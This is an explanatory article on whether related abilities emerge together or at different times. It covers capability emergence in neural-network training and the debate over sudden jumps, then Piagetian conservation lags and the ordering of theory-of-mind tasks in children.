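# Do related capabilities emerge together in training, or at different times?

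## What it means for capabilities to emerge together

A neural network can go from failing a task to passing it over a short stretch of training, or between one model size and the next. Researchers call this the emergence of a capability. If a network has just become able to add three-digit numbers, can it also add five-digit ones, and if not, how long will that take? Developmental psychologists have asked similar questions about children for decades. The answer matters for forecasting harm from AI because many serious harms require a *capability bundle*, a set of abilities that must all be present, in the system or from outside, before the harm is possible. Estimating when the last ability will arrive requires an assumption about how the abilities' arrival times are related.

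Whether abilities emerge at the same time is a separate question from whether anyone can predict their order and the delay between them. Abilities can emerge far apart in training and still follow a regular schedule.

### Training, checkpoints and seeds

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. Training adjusts them in many small steps to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that nobody writes in facts or rules of grammar by hand. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Average loss falls smoothly as training goes on and as models get bigger, but scores on particular tasks often do not change in step with it.

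Researchers track how a model changes during training by testing saved copies of it, called *checkpoints*. Pythia, a family of open language models built for this kind of research, has 154 checkpoints per run: one at the start, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces a different network. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by around 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as redrawing all of them.

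### Capability, emergence time and lag

A *capability* is something a system can do reliably, which in practice means passing a stated test at a stated level. Its *emergence time* is when the system first passes that test. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the first training step at which performance exceeds a threshold. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) requires 50% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row, so that one lucky score does not count. The *lag* between two capabilities is the difference between their emergence times.

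When a capability counts as having emerged depends heavily on the threshold and the scoring rule, so both are part of the definition. Billa trained small networks on eight simple tasks and scored each checkpoint by accuracy and by the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. The probability score crossed its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy crossed 50%. Accuracy at that earlier point was typically between 0 and 15%, so Billa reasonably concludes that the network could not yet do the task and dates the capability by accuracy.

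"Emergence" also has a stricter meaning, which can confuse readers from physics or biology. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would use the word only when a network succeeds because it has formed a new, compressed internal description of its problem, whether or not it succeeded suddenly. Research on the timing of capabilities mostly uses the looser sense, in which a score crosses a threshold.

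### Training time, model size and release date

"Capability B came after capability A" can mean three different things, which people often confuse. It can mean that a single network learned A earlier in training than B. It can mean that, of two fully trained networks of different sizes, the smaller has only A and the larger has both. Or it can refer to the history of the industry, where one company's model had A one year and another company's model had B the next.

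Billa's results show how training time and model size interact. The table gives the training step at which networks of six sizes learned four of the tasks, at the middle of three difficulty levels.

| Task | 405K parameters | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25.2M | 85M | 151M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two numbers | 400 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Addition | 5,700 | 3,100 | 3,900 | 3,200 | 3,500 | 2,600 |
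| Modular arithmetic (remainders) | 6,500 | 5,100 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
| Multiplication | 6,900 | 5,400 | 4,700 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 3,400 |

Each column follows one network through training, so the lags within it are lags in training time. Each row compares networks of different sizes. None of these four tasks "emerges" with size, since networks of every size eventually learn them. Multiplying two two-digit numbers is harder. The smallest network never reached 50% accuracy in its 100,000 steps, while the next four sizes did so between steps 43,000 and 56,000. So the ability appears at 1.8 million parameters as size increases and at around 50,000 steps as training proceeds, and the two figures are not interchangeable.

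Loss makes the two partly comparable, because a small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large model trained briefly. For this reason, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 paper discussed below, records the loss at which each ability appears. Release dates can't be converted this way, and they also reflect better data, new training methods and decisions about what to build. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of instruction following, the ability to carry out a task from a written description. One team found that training on instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters. A second team then got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, and a third used human feedback to make a 1.3-billion-parameter model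 that human raters preferred to much larger ones. Over time, the required size fell by a factor of about fifty. A capability can also appear after training has finished, when somebody finds a better way to prompt the model.

### Four patterns

Suppose researchers repeat a training run many times and record when capabilities A and B cross their thresholds in each run. In *coupled emergence*, both do so at nearly the same time because they share a cause. A test for A then also works as a test for B, though it gives no advance warning of B.

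*Staggered emergence* means that two capabilities, A and B, arrive at clearly different times. How useful this is for forecasting depends on what repeats from run to run. If B always follows A after the same delay, A's arrival can be used to predict when B will arrive. If B always follows A but the delay varies, a forecaster who sees A can start watching for B but can't predict when it will arrive. If the order changes between runs, A's arrival is little help in predicting B's. Addition and multiplication roughly fit the varying-delay pattern in Billa's table. Addition is never later, but the lag ranges from 2,300 steps in the 1.8-million-parameter network to zero in the 85-million-parameter one. A tie in a single run, like this one, isn't enough to establish coupling.

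Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example of changing order in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They trained small networks to compute sixteen output bits, each of which depended on its own three input bits. The networks learned the rules for the outputs in sudden jumps, in different orders and at different times depending on the seed. No rule was inherently harder than another, so there was perhaps no reason to expect a fixed order. Modular arithmetic and multiplication in Billa's table are a less clear example. Multiplication comes later than modular arithmetic at three sizes and earlier at the other three. Where it comes earlier, the gap is only 100 to 300 steps, with checkpoints 100 steps apart, so random initialization could account for it.

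### What "related" can mean

Which pattern to expect depends on how two capabilities are related, and the word covers at least four different things.

Related capabilities may share content, as when two tests draw on the same facts about capital cities but phrase the questions differently. They may also share a *circuit*, a group of network components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Baherwani and colleagues found that continuing a repeated string required two components, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies. Any other task that needed exactly that pair would be a good candidate for coupled emergence. However, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that a circuit may form gradually while the behavior it supports appears suddenly, because an older mechanism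 dominates the output at first. Two tasks that share a circuit could therefore still emerge at different times, if the circuit overtakes the older mechanism sooner in one task than in the other.

One capability may also be part of another. Turning "run" into "RUNNING" takes two operations, forming the *-ing* form and putting it in capitals. One would expect a model to manage each operation before the combination, but we would still not know how much later the combination would emerge. Liu and colleagues, who built many tasks of this kind, caution that they designed the tasks around this dependency and that a model might solve them another way.

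Of the four relations, correlated scores are the weakest evidence about when capabilities emerge. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, a single statistical dimension, the *general factor*, may account for much of the variation in their scores. This correlation describes differences between finished models, so it is compatible with any of the four patterns during training.

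### The dispute over sudden jumps

Most current work on these questions goes back to a debate in 2022 and 2023 about whether capabilities appear abruptly. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance across a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. Their list records the model size at which abilities appeared, not the point in training. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, three-digit addition and subtraction appeared at 13 billion parameters and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion. They added that this scale is "not an immutable property of the ability", since a 62-billion-parameter Google model beat chance on 14 tasks on which older models with 137 and 175 billion parameters did not.

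The 13-billion figure depends on the score chosen as the threshold for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues report three-digit addition scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. With a threshold of 50%, the ability would have emerged at 175 billion instead.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rules had produced the jumps. Over 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, involved one of two all-or-nothing rules, which give credit only if the output matches the target string exactly or only if the model puts the most probability on the correct option. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but used many more test questions,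 they found that the small models had low but nonzero accuracy. They could also create jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote explicitly that large language models might still have emergent abilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two broad knowledge exams rose sharply once loss fell below a certain value, and that this held for smooth scoring rules as well as for accuracy. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), scores on an addition task fell into separate clusters across seeds even under a continuous measure. Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring explains some but not all of the reported jumps, and they regard it as an open question which jumps in behavior reflect a real change of mechanism. Harsh scoring also has a practical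 justification because, as CSET notes, a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that can't do it at all.

For the timing of related abilities, the dispute leaves behind a piece of arithmetic that matters whichever side is right.

### How one cause can produce a lag

A model might have a single underlying ability that starts at zero and grows by one unit per month. If it passes an easy test when the ability reaches 2 and a hard test when it reaches 5, it will pass them in months 2 and 5, even though both results depend entirely on the same ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, also uses a smooth hidden score and a cutoff to explain how gradual progress can look like a sudden jump. Two cutoffs on the same score would produce two jumps at different times.

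The lag in this example is the gap in difficulty divided by the speed of growth. If the speed doubles, the model passes the tests in months 1 and 2.5, so the lag halves. If the ability jumps from 1 to 6 within a week, the model passes both tests that week. One shared cause can therefore look like staggered emergence with a fixed lag, staggered emergence with a variable lag, or coupled emergence, depending only on how steadily the ability grows. But if the tests are accurate and keep the same difficulty, one shared cause cannot make the model pass the harder test first, so a reversal of order between runs is better evidence of separate causes than a lag of any length.

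In the other example, the tasks differ only in their number of steps, and every step is equally hard. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that an answer counts only if every step is right. The model then passes a task of *L* steps with probability *p* to the power *L*. When *p* is 0.50, it scores 50% on a one-step task but solves a ten-step task only about once in 1,024 attempts, so it will most likely score zero on a test of a hundred ten-step questions. Its ten-step score is 11% at *p* = 0.8 and 35% at 0.9, and reaches 50% only when *p* is 0.933. This lag comes entirely from the scoring rule. If each correct step earned credit, the average score on both tasks would be *p*, and both would reach 50% at the same time.

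How long such a lag lasts depends on how fast *p* improves. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a family of models whose loss per token falls as a power of their size *N*, so that *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), where *c* is a constant and α is negative. Setting *p* to the power *L* equal to one half gives the size a model needs for an answer of *L* tokens:

*N* = *c* · (*L* / ln 2)^(1/|α|)

A ten-token answer therefore needs a model 10^(1/|α|) times larger than a one-token answer, which is ten times larger if α is −1 and a hundred times larger if α is −0.5. One smooth curve can produce these long lags, and they are predictable from α, so a lag alone does not show that two capabilities have separate causes. Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but they found that GPT-3's accuracy did fall roughly geometrically as answers got longer. This may be enough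 to explain the step from three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters to longer sums at 175 billion.

### How coarse checkpoints hide a lag

Capabilities that emerge at different times can also appear to emerge together, because any two that arrive between one checkpoint and the next get the same date. Billa saved the early part of each run every 100 steps. Had the interval been 1,000, as in most of a Pythia run, the smallest network would have appeared to learn copying, reversing, comparing and parity all at step 1,000, and modular arithmetic and multiplication together at step 7,000. Liu and colleagues, working with much larger public models, had a checkpoint roughly every 20 billion tokens. Comparisons across model sizes can be coarser still. Schaeffer and colleagues could query GPT-3 at only four sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so all the capabilities gained between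 those two sizes seem to arrive at once.

Widely spaced checkpoints can show which of two events came first but very little about how far apart they were. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracks the ability to continue a repeated sequence, along with a *precursor*, an internal structure that forms before a capability and is needed for it. In OLMo-2, a family of open language models, the precursor was present at 1 billion training tokens, but the ability was not. By the next checkpoint in the comparison, at 21 billion tokens, the ability had appeared. The precursor therefore came first, but the gap could be anything from almost no training to about 21 billion tokens.

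## Conservation tasks: children apply the same logic years apart

Some lags are long enough to show up even when tests are widely spaced. Children typically understand that rolling a ball of clay into a sausage doesn't change the amount of clay about two years before they understand that it doesn't change the weight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described this lag, although his own theory gave reason to expect both insights at about the same age. Psychologists have argued about the cause ever since.

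### The tasks and the ages

*Conservation* is Piaget's term for understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. Klahr and Wallace (2022) describe the classic test in *Cognitive Development*, a reissue of their 1976 book. An experimenter shows a child two equal collections and gets the child to agree that they are equal. The experimenter then changes how one collection looks while the child watches, and asks whether the two are still equal.

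To test number, the experimenter lines up two rows of counters and spreads one row out. Most children under 6 say the longer row now has more. To test liquid, the experimenter pours water from one of two identical glasses into a taller, narrower one. The clay sausage tests *substance*, the amount of stuff, which this literature also calls mass or matter. The weight task uses the same clay, but the two balls start out balanced on a scale, and the experimenter asks whether they will still weigh the same after one changes shape. According to Psychology Notes HQ's *Conservation in Psychology*, children who already conserve substance often expect the reshaped clay to be heavier or lighter. For volume, the experimenter lowers the two pieces into identical glasses of water and asks whether the water will rise equally.

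Many researchers also require the child to give a reason, and they accept three kinds: it is the same clay as before (identity), you could roll it back into a ball (inversion), or it is longer but also thinner (reciprocity).

Piaget reported that children do not conserve number before age 6 or 7, substance before 8, or weight before 10, according to *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts* (Gelman and Baillargeon, 1983). David Elkind repeated the clay tasks in 1961 and found that most of the children he tested conserved substance by 7, but weight only by 9 and volume only by 11, according to *The Horizontal Décalage Hypothesis* (Baucal and Stepanovic, 1999). Elkind's ages for substance and weight are each a year lower than Piaget's, but the lag between them is two years in both sets. These ages describe groups of children, so they do not establish that the lag is two years for each child.

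### Why the lag troubled Piaget's theory

Piaget thought that children's reasoning changes in stages. In the *preoperational* stage, which lasts until about age 6, they judge by how things look. In the *concrete-operational* stage that follows, they can carry out operations, which are mental actions they can reverse. He held that these operations form a single system, a *structure d'ensemble* (structure of the whole), which determines the kinds of problem a child can solve.

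The clay tasks seem to pose the same problem whether the question is about amount, weight or volume. In each, no clay is added or removed, and rolling it back would restore the ball. *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages* points out the difficulty that one cognitive structure is enough for all three, which leaves no structural reason for children to master them at different ages.

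Piaget called such delays *décalages* (French for "time lags") and distinguished two kinds. A *horizontal décalage* is a delay within one stage, between tasks with the same logical structure, such as the delay from substance to weight. A *vertical décalage* is a delay between stages, when a child rebuilds a simpler ability in a new form. For example, a two-year-old can find the way around the house but cannot draw a map of it until years later. A theory of stages predicts vertical décalages, so only the horizontal kind counts against it.

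How much these lags count against Piaget's theory depends on what he claimed. Baucal and Stepanovic read him as saying that a change in the overall structure should change all the skills that depend on it at the same time. Gelman and Baillargeon disagree, pointing out that he never said all concrete-operational abilities appear in perfect synchrony and that he made many claims about which come first. On their reading, the lags don't contradict the theory, but the theory is also much less useful for predicting them. If a child can have a structure for four years before applying it to volume, we can infer little from it about what the child can do this year.

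### Weak correlations

If many tasks depend on one logical structure, children who pass one task should tend to pass the others. But the Montreal psychologists Adrien Pinard and Monique Laurendeau concluded in 1969 that tasks from the same stage correlate poorly. In *Theories of cognitive development*, Barrouillet (2015) lists these poor correlations and the horizontal décalages among the findings that undermined Piaget's logical structures "in a decisive way".

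Gelman and Baillargeon cite several studies with the same result. Tuddenham found a correlation of only 0.28, which was not statistically significant, between putting objects in order of size and working out that A is longer than C when A is longer than B and B is longer than C. Of the 408 children Dimitrovsky and Almy studied, 134 could put objects in order, but only 41 could restore the order after the experimenter had mixed them up. Hamel's 1974 study of number found higher correlations, of 0.50 to 0.80 among different tests of number and 0.45 to 0.66 between those tests and tests of sorting by several properties at once.

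Low correlations are weaker evidence against a common cause than they seem, because a fixed lag between two abilities also produces them. Suppose every child begins to conserve substance at age 8 and weight at age 10, and a researcher tests children evenly spread in age from 6 to 12. Two thirds pass the substance task and one third pass both. The correlation between the two pass-or-fail scores is only 0.5, even though all the children follow the same schedule. If the children are between 7 and 11, it falls to 0.33. Gelman and Baillargeon therefore conclude that low correlations do not settle whether the abilities have a common cause.

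A better test is to look for children who pass the harder task and fail the easier one. *Modeling the child's development of cardinality* (Cara, 1990), a doctoral thesis on how children come to understand number, sorts children into a two-by-two table by whether they pass each task. If two abilities arrive together, nearly every child passes both or fails both. If one always comes first, some children pass only the easier task, but hardly any pass only the harder one.

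### When the order fails

The ages at which children pass these tasks don't fit some of Piaget's predictions about order. He argued that children build the concept of number out of two other abilities, classifying things and arranging them in order. The usual test of classification is *class inclusion*, in which a child is shown six roses and four tulips and asked whether there are more roses or more flowers. Most children conserve number by 6 or 7, but they do not fully grasp class inclusion until 9 or 10. Since a prerequisite can't develop after the ability that depends on it, either Piaget was wrong about the dependence or answering the flower question takes a lot more than classification.

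Even when a group of children shows a clear order of difficulty across tasks, individual children may not follow it. Kofsky ranked a series of classification tasks by difficulty in 1966, and a later team found the same overall ranking, but only 27% of Kofsky's children had patterns of success that fit it. Some of this misfit is probably noise, because one careless answer in a long series of tasks can spoil a child's pattern. This difference between group and individual order matters for any ordered scale of development, including later scales of social understanding.

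Tests of the same children over several years are more informative than group averages. Tomlinson-Keasey and colleagues followed 38 children this way. Thirteen passed class inclusion before they conserved amount, 12 passed it afterwards, and 13 passed both at the same testing session. If both tests were accurate, these differences in order would be strong evidence that the two abilities have at least partly separate causes. But random test errors could also produce this even split if each child gained both abilities at the same time. Gelman and Baillargeon call estimating those errors a statistical nightmare, because nobody knows whether they are equally common on every task.

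### Experiments with closely matched tasks

Baucal and Stepanovic tested how consistent children are when tasks differ as little as possible. They gave 72 first- and second-graders three versions of the water task. Glass A started with the same amount of water as glass B in the first version, less in the second, and more in the third. The unequal versions used misleading water levels. If A held more, the experimenter poured B into a narrower glass until the levels matched, and the child had to realize that A still held more. To pass a version, a child had to give right answers and acceptable reasons on two different pourings.

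Thirty-nine children passed all three versions and 24 failed all three, so 63 of the 72, or 87.5%, were consistent. In a comment on the paper, Christopher Lalonde compared the number of inconsistent children with the number expected if success on each version were independent of success on the others. His measure is

DEL = (expected inconsistent − observed inconsistent) / expected inconsistent

which is 0 when the versions are unrelated and 1 when every child is consistent. His figures imply about 39 inconsistent children by chance, against 9 observed, which gives a DEL of 0.77.

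The second experiment used three materials and 300 other children. Each child had only one material, again in three versions. Baucal and Stepanovic write in their abstract that older children passed "all 3 tasks", which reads as if each child had tried all three materials.

| Material | Children | Mean age | Passed all three versions | Failed all three | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 98 | 5 years 11 months | 29 | 48 | 21 |
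| Pearls | 100 | 7 years 3 months | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| Water | 102 | 7 years 10 months | 35 | 46 | 21 |

Of the 300 children, 239 (79.7%) either passed all three versions or failed all three. So children start to pass the equal and unequal versions of a task at about the same time, which is good evidence that near-identical tasks are coupled. This result doesn't show whether children learn to pass the number and water tasks together, because no child attempted both. The similar pass rates in the table fit the usual lag, since the children who worked with water were almost two years older than those who worked with number. However, Baucal and Stepanovic chose the age groups on the assumption that the lag existed.

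Baucal and Stepanovic suggest that the inconsistent fifth may be measurement error, which is plausible. If each child either can or can't conserve, and each version independently gives the wrong verdict with probability *e*, all three versions agree with probability 1 − 3*e*(1 − *e*). An error rate of 7% per version is then enough to bring agreement down to 80%. But random errors should be spread evenly, and the inconsistent results were not. Among the 21 inconsistent children in the number group, 16 failed the version with equal rows but passed the one in which A started with fewer. Among the 21 in the water group, 10 passed only the version with equal glasses. The starting amounts evidently mattered, in opposite ways for the two materials, and Baucal and Stepanovic leave the reason open.

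Robert Siegler's 1981 study, which Gelman and Baillargeon discuss, comes closer to a fair comparison across materials. He gave children aged 3 to 9 matched sets of 24 problems on number, liquid and clay. In some problems he added or removed material, and in others he only rearranged it, so that each child's pattern of answers would show which rule the child was using. The simplest rule is to judge by one visible dimension, such as the length of a row or the height of the water, while the most advanced is to judge by whether the experimenter added, removed or only rearranged material.

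Results for liquid and clay were very similar. Children used either the simplest rule or the most advanced one, and some still used the simplest rule at 9. Conservation of number developed much earlier. Many children aged 4 to 6 already used the advanced rule or a mixture of the two, and almost all 7-year-olds used the advanced rule. So even with the same task format, conservation of liquid and clay emerged together, and conservation of number came earlier.

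Siegler's explanation is that number offers more ways to get the right answer. A child can count the counters, pair them off, or reason about what the experimenter did, whereas with liquid and clay only the last method works. He also showed adults only the final displays, not what the experimenter had done beforehand. They were always right about number, often because they counted, but scored only about 60% on liquid and clay. Gelman and Baillargeon accept this explanation but think it leaves out the main question, which is what a young child must already understand about number to know that counting would help.

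### Rival explanations

Piaget explained the age gaps by proposing that some materials resist the logic more than others. He thought a child needs the right structure to pass any conservation task, but must also see how it applies to the material. If he was right, children should be consistent within one material, as Baucal and Stepanovic found, and should master the materials in the same order. But there is no agreed measure of resistance apart from the age at which children succeed, so saying that weight is more resistant than substance only repeats that children master it later. Baucal and Stepanovic reply that the hypothesis does more than describe the ages, because it includes two causes, structure and content. Their experiments support the role of structure much better than they support any particular ranking of contents.

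Measuring resistance by how misleading the display is would probably miss part of it. *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain* treats the number task as a test of whether children can suppress their first intuition that a longer row has more. But children also do better after changes that leave the display unchanged. Ellen Markman gave 4- and 5-year-olds the standard number task, calling the objects "soldiers" or "trees" for one group and "an army" or "a forest" for the other. The first group did poorly, while the second averaged 3.2 right answers out of 4. McGarrigle and Donaldson found that children aged 4 to 6 were much more likely to conserve if a naughty teddy bear messed up the row, seemingly by accident. At least part of the difficulty seems to be working out what the adult is asking.

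Another group of explanations starts from working memory, the amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Juan Pascual-Leone proposed that this capacity is one unit at about age 3 and grows by one unit every two years until it reaches seven at 15. Two tasks with the same logic can then need different numbers of units, and each extra unit delays success by two years. By his schedule children reach three, four and five units at 7, 9 and 11, which match Elkind's ages for substance, weight and volume. The match proves little unless someone counts the units each task needs without first looking at the ages. With such a count, the theory would make unusually strong predictions: all children should master the tasks in the same order, the lag should be calculable in advance, and children should master tasks with equal demands at the same age even if the tasks' subjects have nothing in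 common.

Robbie Case also explained development in terms of working memory, but he thought total capacity mattered less than how efficiently children use it. For example, as counting becomes faster and more automatic, it leaves more working memory for other things. On his account, the lag between tasks is less fixed, because practice with a particular material can free up capacity and help children succeed earlier.

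Kurt Fischer expected much more variation. In his theory, children build skills separately in each domain from experience in it, so uneven development is normal. A child's general level sets only an upper limit, which becomes visible when the material is familiar and an adult gives plenty of help. The theory implies that lags should differ between children with different experience, that the order in which skills appear might even reverse, and that practice in one domain should help little in another.

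Children's concepts may also still be changing. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, studied how children aged 3 to 9 think about size, weight, density and matter, to test whether ideas that adults keep apart begin as a single concept. A child who has not yet separated weight from density might think that squashing clay makes it heavier. Such a child has the logic of conservation but does not yet have a separate concept of weight to apply it to. Cara's account of number is also limited to one domain, but it keeps the idea of a single structure. Cara concluded from three experiments that children apply the same number structure first to single sets, as when they copy a set of objects, then to comparisons between sets, and finally to the sets of sets that Piaget's task involves.

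Measurement error could account for the low correlations, the misfits in Kofsky's ranking and perhaps the even split among the 38 children. It explains the lag itself less well. If children came to conserve substance and weight at the same time, and the tests were equally accurate, random errors would make as many children pass weight first as substance first, and the average ages would be equal. Errors could produce a two-year lag only if they were mostly in one direction, with the weight task regularly failing children who do understand. The weight task would then be harder for some other reason, which would still need to be found.

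### What training shows

If a child needs two more years of growth to extend an idea to a new material, a short lesson should not be enough. By the early 1980s, reviewers had concluded that training does affect conservation, contrary to what psychologists had long believed.

Rochel Gelman's 1969 experiment used 5-year-olds who had failed to conserve number, length, liquid and clay. She gave them 32 sets of six problems about number and length. In each problem, the children chose which two of three rows were the same or different, and she told them whether they were right. As she rearranged the rows, length stopped being a reliable guide to number, so the children had to attend to number. Afterwards they were nearly perfect on number and length. They also gave correct answers and explanations on most of the liquid and clay problems, which she had not taught. The gains lasted for the two to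 three weeks of follow-up.

Gold's 1978 experiment was far shorter. Children of about 5½ had eight trials in which they counted two rows and then said whether the numbers were the same. Of the 29 children, 22 then passed one standard test of number conservation and 20 passed another. Six weeks later, 19 of them also passed a test of liquid conservation, and scores were slightly higher after 14 weeks. None of the 19 children in a comparison group, who saw the same rows without being told to count, ever passed a conservation test.

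Botvin and Murray worked with first-graders who had failed conservation tasks on substance, weight, amount and number. Some discussed the substance and weight tasks with classmates who could already conserve, and others watched an experimenter test other children. Both groups improved dramatically on substance and weight, and also on number and length, which the training had not covered. The original conservers tended to explain that a change in one dimension made up for a change in another, or that one could reverse the change, while the newly trained children more often pointed out that nobody had added or taken anything away, so they were not simply copying what they had heard.

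These results are hard to reconcile with a strict capacity theory. Eight counting trials can't plausibly give a child an extra unit of working memory, and first-graders learned to conserve weight about three years ahead of Piaget's age for it. Case's version fits the results better, since training might reduce how much a task demands. Children also transferred more from number to liquid than one would expect if they built each skill from scratch. Gelman and Baillargeon conclude that preschoolers must already have understood something about quantity, because so little experience brought it out. Gold interprets the results as children learning what the experimenter's question meant rather than acquiring a new concept.

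This evidence has limits. As Gelman and Baillargeon describe them, none of the three experiments included volume, the last conservation children acquire. Botvin and Murray included weight, but as one of the tasks they demonstrated, so their result doesn't show transfer to weight. Other training programs failed, and untrained preschoolers reliably fail the standard tasks. Siegler reported in 1978 that 5-year-olds benefit less from the same training than older children who start with the same rule, partly because the younger children take in less of the relevant information. The lag is probably not fixed, but a child's age still affects how easily training can shorten it.

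### Broad stages and the neo-Piagetian reply

Gelman and Baillargeon found little evidence for major stages of the kind Piaget described. Preschoolers could do more than his theory allowed, and older children seemed to work out concepts in separate domains without one structure to integrate them. Gelman and Baillargeon did not reject structure altogether, but they expected the structures behind arithmetic to differ from those behind explanations of cause and effect. They also thought that development within a single domain might still go in stages. The evidence for this was thin too, since Evans had found no correlation between the ages at which schoolchildren grasped zero, infinity and negative numbers.

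Pascual-Leone, Case, Fischer and Graeme Halford became known as neo-Piagetians because they kept the idea of general levels of development but replaced Piaget's explanation of them. The theorists who relied on working memory treated a child's level as a limit on how complex the child's reasoning can be, so uneven performance below that limit is consistent with their theories. In his later work Case added *central conceptual structures*, each covering a broad area such as quantity, space or social behavior. Once children have learned the core of the quantity structure, they can quickly pick up arithmetic, balance-beam problems and street numbering, but it does not help them with stories. So he expected abilities to emerge close together within an area and at different times across areas.

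According to Barrouillet, psychologists largely gave up stages and turned to separate theories of memory, language, reasoning and other functions, with the neo-Piagetians as notable exceptions. He considers a single theory of all cognitive development out of reach for now. The idea of a general influence has survived in a weaker form. Susan Carey and colleagues, whose work he discusses, attribute the broad changes that Piaget explained by stages to *executive functions*, the skills of holding a goal in mind, switching between rules and suppressing a first response. They see the growth of particular concepts, such as children's understanding of living things, as a distinct process that draws on these skills.

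## Understanding other minds: a stable order that culture can change

The delay between conservation tasks, Piaget's horizontal décalage, is puzzling because the tasks seem to need the same logic. Children's understanding of other people's minds, which psychologists call *theory of mind*, also develops piece by piece, but the pieces are different ideas about one subject. Theory of mind includes knowing that people act on what they want and believe, even when they want something the child doesn't or believe something untrue.

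For a long time, research on theory of mind relied heavily on one kind of test. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes a typical version. Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves, someone moves it to a cupboard, and the child has to say where Jill will look when she comes back. Younger children consistently choose the cupboard, where the toy really is. Older children choose the drawer. Children in every country studied make this change, typically in the preschool years. Because this test covers only one idea about other minds, researchers couldn't use it alone to find out whether children learn several such ideas in a fixed order. In 2004 the psychologists Henry Wellman and David Liu published a scale of five tasks that made this possible.

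### The five tasks

An experimenter acts out each story with toy figures or pictures. The tasks use similar wording and formats, so differences in difficulty should come mostly from the ideas they test. The table lists the tasks from easiest to hardest for American children, with an example of each.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Different desires | The child would rather have a biscuit, but a man in the story prefers carrots. Which snack will he choose? |
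| Different beliefs | The child guesses that a lost cat is in the bushes, but its owner thinks it is in the garage. Where will she look? |
| Access to knowledge | The child has seen a toy dog in a closed drawer. Does a girl who has never looked inside know what is there? |
| False belief | The child has found a toy pig in a box for sticking plasters. What will a boy who hasn't opened the box think it contains? |
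| Hidden emotion | Other children laugh at a boy, who doesn't want them to see that he minds. How does he really feel, and how does he try to look? |

The second and third tasks are easy to confuse. In the cat story, nobody knows the answer, and the child has to accept that someone else's guess may differ. In the drawer story, the child knows the answer and has to realize that the girl doesn't.

### Testing the order with a Guttman scale

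Tasks form a *Guttman scale* if anyone who passes a harder one also passes all the easier ones. Only six of the 32 possible patterns of passing and failing five tasks fit the scale, such as passing the three easiest and failing the other two. A child who passes the tasks on desires, beliefs and false belief but fails the one on access to knowledge does not fit, because false belief is supposed to be harder than access to knowledge.

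In *The Mind Behind the Message* (2012), Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter reported results for 68 typically developing Australian children aged 3 to 11, and added a sixth task, on sarcasm. A boy promises a lovely sunny day for a picnic, it pours with rain, and a girl says, "It's a lovely day for a picnic." The child has to explain why she said it. The results of 59 of the 68 children (87%) fit the six-step order exactly. The scale's *reproducibility* was 0.98, which means that about 98% of the individual results could be reconstructed from only the number of tasks each child passed, assuming they were the easiest ones.

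Both figures slightly overstate how well the scale fits, because nearly all the children passed the first three tasks, which left few opportunities to break the order. If results on the six tasks were unrelated but had the same pass rates, about 58% of children would still fit the order. Peterson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the four hardest tasks alone, and 65 of the 68 children fit. They also compared the sarcasm and hidden emotion tasks directly. Of the 19 children who passed only one of the two, 17 passed hidden emotion.

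This is a much better fit than Kofsky found for classification tasks, though the shorter series may explain part of the difference. Hiller, Weber and Young, in *The validity and scalability of the theory of mind scale*, replicated the five-step scale with 68 children, some as young as 2. *Skalierung von “Theory of Mind“-Aufgaben*, a study of 107 German children aged 3 to 5, also confirmed the scale, but children did better, and fit the scale better, when the experimenter gave the tasks from easiest to hardest. Some of the fit can therefore come from the order in which the tasks are given. Peterson and colleagues varied that order, although they always began with one of the three easiest tasks.

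A Guttman scale shows that an order exists but not why. Each idea might depend on the one before it, or a single growing ability might let children understand desires first and sarcasm last. A single testing session also can't show a child moving from one step to the next. In *Longitudinal Theory of Mind (ToM) Development From Preschool to Adolescence*, Wellman and Peterson (2018) followed 107 children aged 3 to 13 for an average of a year and a half. The six-step scale also described these children's progress over time, whether they were developing typically or their understanding was late because of deafness or autism.

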